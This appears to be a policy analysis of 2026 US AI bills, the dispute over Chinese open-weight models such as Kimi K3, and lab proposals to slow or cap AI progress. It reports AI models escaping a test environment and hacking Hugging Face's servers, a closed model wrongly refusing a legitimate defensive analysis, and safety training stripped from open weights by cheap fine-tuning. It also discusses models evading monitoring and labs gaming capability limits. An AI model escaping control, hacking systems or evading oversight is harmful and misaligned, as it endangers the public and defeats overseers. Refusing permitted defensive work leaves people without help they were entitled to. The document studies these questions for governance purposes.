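By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious alternatives, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

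| Matter | Executive order | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the criteria | NSA director | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator |
| Who tests models | Government | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Permission needed to release | No, according to the text | No, but the government can block a model | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards and the government can block them |

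MONITOR is closest to what critics say the administration already does, and Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the current approach. A formal licence restricts developers more than a voluntary review does, but a developer might still prefer it to the current arrangement if the law stated what the developer had to prove and how long officials could take. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

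Trahan told Nolan's newsletter that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian regulator normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend its decision if someone sues. But civilian agencies can also act privately, as Commerce did when it used a private letter against Anthropic. To protect developers, a law would have to require published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision, though it could still keep the test questions secret. The Center for American Progress wants court review and a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

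The original July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Because the definition is in the bill text, a developer can read it before training anything. The developer would still have to estimate whether its model posed such a risk, which is much harder than checking a compute threshold, but it could at least argue with the regulator about the same question.

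The July version also divided developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its sponsors said that tying coverage to AI spending would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly proposed regulating companies based on their research budgets.

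How a law affects the small developers it covers depends largely on who pays for testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations to do the testing. If developers have to hire them, the fee will take a larger share of a small company's revenue, and the testers will have a reason to please the large laboratories that give them the most work. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would avoid both problems if taxpayers funded them, although the government would need far more skilled staff than it has now. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Large and small companies would have the same duty, but one big judgment could bankrupt a start-up that lacks a large company's insurance.

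The leading laboratories are also trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. If so, Anthropic was lobbying for looser rules rather than for barriers against its competitors.

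The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The administration also keeps adding its own requirements. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

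## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and the federal review of frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting the Chinese models by other means. A restriction might make some cyberattacks harder, but it would also remove some of OpenAI and Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

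### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

OpenAI had raised the idea more than a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek's R1 showed how close Chinese developers had come. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but moving many more countries into the top one. Data centres in top-tier countries might then have to give up Chinese chips and Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

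It is unclear whether that meant all Chinese models or only those with these faults. The Internet Governance Project (2025) read it as a call to ban Chinese models throughout the top tier, and accused OpenAI of cloaking protectionism in "democratic garb".

The privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to the company, but not to downloaded weights, because a firm that runs the model on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. OpenAI also worried that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. That concern does apply to downloaded weights, since any hidden flaw would be in the weights themselves. It is a good reason to keep such models out of power grids, but a weaker reason to keep them from a company that designs websites.

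The Commerce Department gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule two months later, so the proposal lost the tiers it depended on. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the government considered several measures of its own in 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans.

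### Kimi K3's price and performance

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Those prices understate the cost of using the model, because it uses many tokens per task. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports the average cost per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 therefore cost about half as much as Opus but only 10% less than Sol.

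Kimi K3 beat both Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Moonshot itself said the model's overall performance trailed both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. After a week of use, a Semafor columnist called the early technical verdict "meh". Kimi K3 was good enough to take customers from the American leaders, but not to overtake them.

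Dean Ball wondered on X whether California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office would try to make Moonshot comply with their rules. California's rules probably did not apply, because training Kimi K3 is unlikely to have reached the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sections, for each token, which implies about 50 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 33 trillion training tokens. It would reach California's only after about 333 trillion, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used for V3.

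### Who asked for what

Most of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic sought restrictions comes from unnamed sources. The Information reported that both companies were quietly lobbying the US government to review the models of lagging competitors such as Meta as well as their own, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times also reported that both companies cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies came forward with an idea for banning open-source models.

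Both companies took a different position in public. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" and that they showed the need for a "coherent national framework". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The public and private accounts could both be true, because a company can warn officials about Chinese models and hope for some restriction without asking for a general ban on open weights.

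Ball's remarks made the suspicion much worse. He had by then joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, and shortly after Kimi K3 came out he posted a list of observations about it. He guessed that the administration would realise its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around Chinese models. He wrote that agencies need only "issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), without banning anything. His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified".

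Critics took this as OpenAI's plan to get rid of a competitor. Ball later said he had been trying to "describe reality as I see it", including parts he disliked. He thought open models were not yet too dangerous to release, but were approaching that point, and that governments would tolerate less risk than he would. He also conceded that his account had become "a form of commercial speech, whether I like it or not". Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange at length, accepts that the post was a prediction. That seems right, though a prediction that describes a method and calls it the best strategy is easy to mistake for advice. The post is weak evidence of what OpenAI asked the government to do.

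A bank that reads a vague official warning about a Moonshot model will probably drop it, leaving Moonshot with no rule to challenge or evidence to rebut. Officials would at least have to state the legal basis for a formal ban.

David Sacks, still an outside adviser to the White House, made the charge of capture directly, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks invests in AI companies, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

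On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX joined later. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included eight of Anthropic's eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing, so these partners did not think closed models were enough, even with early access to the best one for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

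The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argues that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. But as Shepard (2026) points out, it never mentions China or Moonshot, so a company could easily sign it while hoping for limits on Chinese models in particular.

Everyone in the dispute had money at stake, as Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observes.

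| Party | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the letter and wants a national framework | Sells closed models, and also has an open one |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban, but wants chip controls, action against copying and mandatory tests | Sells closed models |
| Nvidia | Opposes limits on open weights | Sells the chips that run them |
| Microsoft and Google | Signed the letter | Sell access to models through their cloud services |
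| Replit | Opposes a ban | Builds its coding product on other companies' models |

Since the interests point both ways, they cancel out as evidence. The safety claims need testing separately.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate classifiers that screen questions and answers, and watches accounts for suspicious behaviour. If all these safeguards fail, the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

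Most of these safeguards do not apply to downloaded weights. The classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, which the user's copy never contacts. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. That experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models can have the same weakness, but OpenAI can close or monitor such a service.

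If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from its website, anyone who already had the file could still use and copy it. Moonshot could publish a safer version, but a criminal would have no reason to install it. Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

Kimi K3's size provides some protection against misuse for now, because few users own enough chips to run it. Most will rent it from a cloud company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. A well-funded criminal group or an intelligence agency could still run its own copy, and the protection weakens as smaller models become as capable.

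### How dangerous Kimi K3 was

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. One of the two main exercises reported in CAISI (2026), ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking until then. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

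The second exercise was the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview had completed in the spring. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best closed models to step 28.5. Because Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

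These results are somewhat reassuring about the summer of 2026. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and included an intentional route for the attacker. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if the tasks are independent. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides similar evidence, reporting no verified solutions on its hardest set of problems.

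But the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal with a paid account would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For that criminal, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and a closed model was smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 may even have been more useful.

Open models were also catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. Before Kimi K3, the British institute had estimated that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months a year earlier, by Mowshowitz's reading of its report. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the institute's warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare".

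Moonshot's next model supported the warning. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about ten points of a gain of more than 50. One advantage of removing material over teaching a model to refuse is that users cannot recover the missing skill by stripping out refusals. A determined user could still train the skill back in, and the score of 81% suggests that most of it comes from general coding ability.

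In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are evidence of harm from open weights, but they also show that criminals could still use resold access if the weights were closed.

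A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would do very little to prevent misuse because, as Amodei himself said, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A hacker in another country could keep using the models after American software companies had lost them. Amodei added that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. This admission goes against his company's interest and is probably the best argument anyone made against the ban.

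A ban on Chinese models would also have taken a tool away from some defenders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, which misclassified the work as hacking and refused, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face then ran the Chinese GLM-5.2 on its own machines and got the analysis it needed. The episode shows why a defender might want an open model in reserve, but it does not prove that open models are better for defence, because a better filter on the closed model would have solved the same problem.

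Amodei disputes the industry letter's broader claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects biology to favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The cyber results are not evidence either way on biology. Mowshowitz was concerned that open models get no standard testing for biological risks. If a future open model could do what Amodei fears, the argument for letting developers publish such weights would fail, even though the argument that a ban only inconveniences honest companies would still hold.

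### The allegation of copying

Many officials attacked Kimi K3 on different grounds. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale, training its own model on Fable's answers. Moonshot was also alleged to have used a platform designed to avoid detection and relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions were possible.

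Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models, and the release dates give its denial some support. Fable 5 had been publicly available for a total of less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, because the June export order interrupted Fable 5's release. The researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Michiel Bakker, of MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results.

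Other evidence suggests that distillation played a part. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account would have been very conspicuous. One user found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation, but clearly far from all of it. That view fits most of the evidence, and Kimi K3 may have been distilled from an older Claude model.

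Even if Moonshot used distillation, training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, that would not make Kimi K3 more dangerous than an equally capable model Moonshot had built alone. It may have made Kimi K3 less dangerous, because Anthropic's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about hacking from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for the model's weak hacking results.

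Distillation matters more to the contest between countries. Amodei argues that it lets Chinese laboratories get much more out of their limited supply of chips and stay within months of the American frontier. That is a reason to stop fraudulent accounts. Stout would leave this to the companies that run the services, since they see the payments, proxies and patterns of questions long before a regulator does. Just Security would send complaints of theft to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can bar infringing imports after hearing evidence. Either approach would require someone to show what Moonshot took, but a security ban would let the government act without showing it.

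The industry letter warns against confusing ordinary distillation with theft, because developers also use the technique to improve their own models. A broad rule against distillation could affect open models that have nothing to do with Moonshot.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety as well as access. Few countries can train a frontier model. If the others cannot download one, their companies and agencies will use unapproved tools, depend on foreign cloud services, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors will then see almost none of the activity that they could otherwise have partly seen.

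The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. A rule that most people evade may be useless against everyday misuse but still worth having against a rare catastrophe, where cutting the number of people with access from a million to a thousand would matter a great deal.

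A more precise objection is that the most dangerous modifications fall far below the threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider, because removing safeguards takes only a few dozen examples and a few minutes.

Gomes would move the controls into the chips. New chips would contain tamper-resistant parts that can prove how the chips are being used without revealing the data. Three rules would apply at first. The chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models could run only on verified machines, so that nobody could copy them freely. Chips would also check in periodically with an oversight authority, and work less well if they failed to.

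Older chips would stay outside the system for years, and Gomes acknowledges that it would depend on the cooperation of very few companies, mainly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The second rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a model that runs only on approved machines lacks the openness that made it valuable to poorer countries. Whoever ran the check-ins could also slow down a country's computers from abroad. Gomes proposes that regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union verify compliance, which would reduce that danger if they really controlled the decision.

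### One safety standard for every model

Amodei and Just Security agree on a simpler alternative, which is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or Chinese, for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Just Security would let a model into the American market only if it passed. China would have little basis to object to the principle, since it already makes developers submit models for screening, though for political content. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States had no detailed standards for its own models at the time.

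Applying the same test to Chinese and American models would remove the crudest form of protectionism, because a safe Chinese model would pass and a dangerous American one would fail. In practice, the test would still affect open and closed models differently. Suppose two models are equally able to write exploits. The closed one passes because its classifiers block nearly all dangerous requests. Any user can remove the open one's safeguards, so examiners must test it without them, and it fails. This difference is justified, because the open model makes more of that ability available to the public. But once models in general reach that level, the test becomes a ban on open weights at the frontier, which protects closed developers even though they deny wanting protection.

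That outcome would be acceptable if the bar reflected serious harm and an independent body set it. If closed developers helped to set the bar just below the best open model, the outcome would be hard to distinguish from regulatory capture. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and would use tests to decide whether new training methods can make open weights safe. Some of these methods might eventually let an open model pass the tests.

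Enforcement is the other difficulty. An American agency could keep a model that fails the test off American cloud services, but not off a server in Shenzhen or a hacker's hard drive. A test works only before release, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks China's participation may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Until China takes part, a failed test would mostly restrict law-abiding users, just as a ban would.

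### What a ban would cost users in poorer countries

An American ban would not directly bind a hospital in Kenya, but it could still affect one through the cloud. According to Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the specialised chips that large models need. Officials discussed forbidding American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. A Kenyan user who rents Kimi K3 from an American company might then have to switch to a Chinese host, contrary to the policy's aim of limiting Chinese influence.

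OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have gone further. A developing country that qualified for the top tier might have had to keep certain Chinese models out of its data centres in return for American chips.

The financial loss would depend on which Chinese model users lost and what replaced it. A government agency that ran a million tasks a year at the average cost would pay about $940,000 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 million for Sol, so switching from Kimi K3 to Sol would cost it about $100,000 more a year. If Opus 4.8 were the only substitute, the increase would be about $860,000. Smaller Chinese models cost much less than Kimi K3, and more poor countries could run them on equipment they already own. For these users, losing control would matter more than the added expense. They can adapt an open model to a local language, keep patients' records in the country, and continue using it if Washington withdraws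 a closed model, as it did in June.

Poorer countries are also more vulnerable to a dangerous open model, because their hospitals and utilities are often slow to install patches. Their governments therefore have good reason to want both continued access to open models and a test for the most capable ones, and they had no part in the American argument about either.

### What was decided by December 2026

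The administration backed away from broad action after the industry's protest. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and the ban on cloud business. They then turned to making American models more competitive. According to another report cited by The Decoder, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* called the question of Chinese open models "far from resolved".

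The law would have made a complete ban difficult. As Stout explains, the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company but not what they may download from it, and the main emergency powers act exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Limits on government purchasing and cloud hosting would have a better chance of surviving a lawsuit.

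Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the* (2026) advised Britain not to follow if Washington tightened its restrictions. It argued that recent American measures might help OpenAI and Anthropic to "jockey for position" but did little to govern what the technology can do.

No general American ban on Chinese open weights was publicly known by early December. The government instead acted on chips, with a November 2026 export rule that covers Thailand, where Moonshot had allegedly used Nvidia servers, and large-scale remote computing for Chinese companies. The rule is close to what Amodei had asked for and may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect existing ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's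 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

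## The leading laboratories' proposals to slow or cap AI progress

In the autumn of 2026, the companies closest to reaching any future limit on AI progress began proposing limits themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted frontier developers to slow down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted them to agree not to pass certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. The choice matters commercially because a shared slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage, while a cap on ability tends to let rivals catch up.

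### Amodei's plan for slower progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

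Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

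The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November.

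On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include some way to pace the frontier as a whole. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection from state laws and lawsuits would be unlikely to make these requests, but they fit poorly with the weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in October.

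Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that on 21 September OpenAI had answered the first essay by calling for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. Critics saw both moves as partly an attempt to entrench the leading companies against smaller rivals.

### Who would check

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR, the non-profit that Amodei names as an example, can report its findings but cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. The objection applies to the voluntary arrangement more than to the whole plan, since Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. Until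 they do, a company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

Amodei notes with approval that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But the White House commitment that AI executives signed on 29 September leaves auditing to company boards. American companies also choose their own financial auditors, usually through a board committee, but the law requires those audits, a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sue over false accounts. An AI company's board could choose a lenient auditor, narrow the questions or keep a bad result to itself, and no public rule yet defines what a safety audit must cover. The arrangement also suits established companies, which already have audit committees.

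### Perplexity as a limit

Altman and Brockman published their plan on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The measure they suggested, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that it could be a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

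Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any later training. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is based on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal under which a laboratory would promise not to let its models' loss fall below an agreed figure until it could monitor AI behaviour well enough. A lower loss means a stronger model. The article gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token. When the loss reached about 0.76, which corresponds to about 47%, the company's models began to solve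 open problems in mathematics.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in American and European law, which is that it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method as well as when the developer uses more chips. For this reason, a METR commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier. California's and New York's laws start at 10²⁶ operations, so they could miss some of the most capable models.

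Laboratories might reach a limit on pretraining loss soon after it is proposed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A laboratory would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one. If officials took a year to agree on such a limit, the leading laboratories would probably have passed it already.

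### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but found three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a stronger example from the same post, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

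Laboratories could also evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Most measures of ability reward companies for making their models look stronger than they are, which customers and rivals have reason to expose. This limit would instead reward making a model look weaker, and customers would have no reason to object to that.

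The last and most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous even if everybody obeyed it. The limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

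Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. The way a model divides text into tokens can change the result too. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80. The second model has the lower average, but the first predicts the passage better because its total loss is 225, against 240 for the second.

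An independent body could solve much of this by writing new test material that no model had seen and measuring loss per character. Nobody has proposed to run such a body, and according to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. Without them, a smaller developer could not verify that OpenAI had reached a limit, or tell whether it had reached one itself.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several. The others would cover a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators could check the results. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but they would take more staff to run and more judgement to combine.

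### How a cap and a speed limit affect competitors

An example with invented scores shows how the designs differ. A leading company's model scores 100 on an agreed measure, a follower's scores 70, and each gains 10 points a quarter. The table gives the leader's score first.

| After | No limit | Cap at 110 | Both at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 |
| 1 quarter | 110 and 80 | 110 and 80 | 105 and 75 |
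| 2 quarters | 120 and 90 | 110 and 90 | 110 and 80 |
| 3 quarters | 130 and 100 | 110 and 100 | 115 and 85 |
| 4 quarters | 140 and 110 | 110 and 110 | 120 and 90 |

With the cap, the follower catches up in four quarters. At half speed the gap stays at 30 points, but the leader's lead in time doubles, because the follower needs six quarters to reach the leader's starting score instead of the three it would need without a limit. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that is true of the leader in the last column.

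A speed limit could apply to only some companies. If only the leader slowed to 5 points a quarter, the follower would catch up in six quarters, at 130. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Applying that principle to pacing would make a speed limit much better for challengers than the version in the table, but less effective for safety, since the follower would reach dangerous abilities as early as it would without a limit.

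OpenAI's proposed limits are also temporary, because a company may pass one after showing that its safeguards are adequate. If the leader reaches 110 after one quarter, spends two more getting approval and then resumes its progress, it will be at 140 by the end of the sixth quarter. The follower reaches 110 after four quarters. If it also needs two quarters for approval, it will still be at 110 when the leader reaches 140, which restores the old gap of 30. If it needs four because it has fewer safety researchers, it will be 50 points behind when it gets approval. But if it could adopt safeguards the leader had already published and pass at once, the gap would stay at 10.

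The approval process therefore matters more to competition than the level of the cap. The leader would have strong reasons to help design the test, and a test based on its own monitoring system would be easiest for it to pass. Requiring companies that pass to share their methods, in confidence where necessary, would help followers and probably improve safety.

### Models that nobody outside has used

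The example assumes that everyone knows how advanced the leader is. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

If the leader in the example sells a model that scores 100 but has one that scores 120 in its laboratory, it has already passed the cap of 110. The companies could agree that it must stop using the stronger model, but they would need someone inside the laboratory to check. If they instead exempted existing models, the leader would keep its advantage. A cap that covered only released models would be worse still, because the leader could use its unreleased model to speed up its research while appearing to respect the limit.

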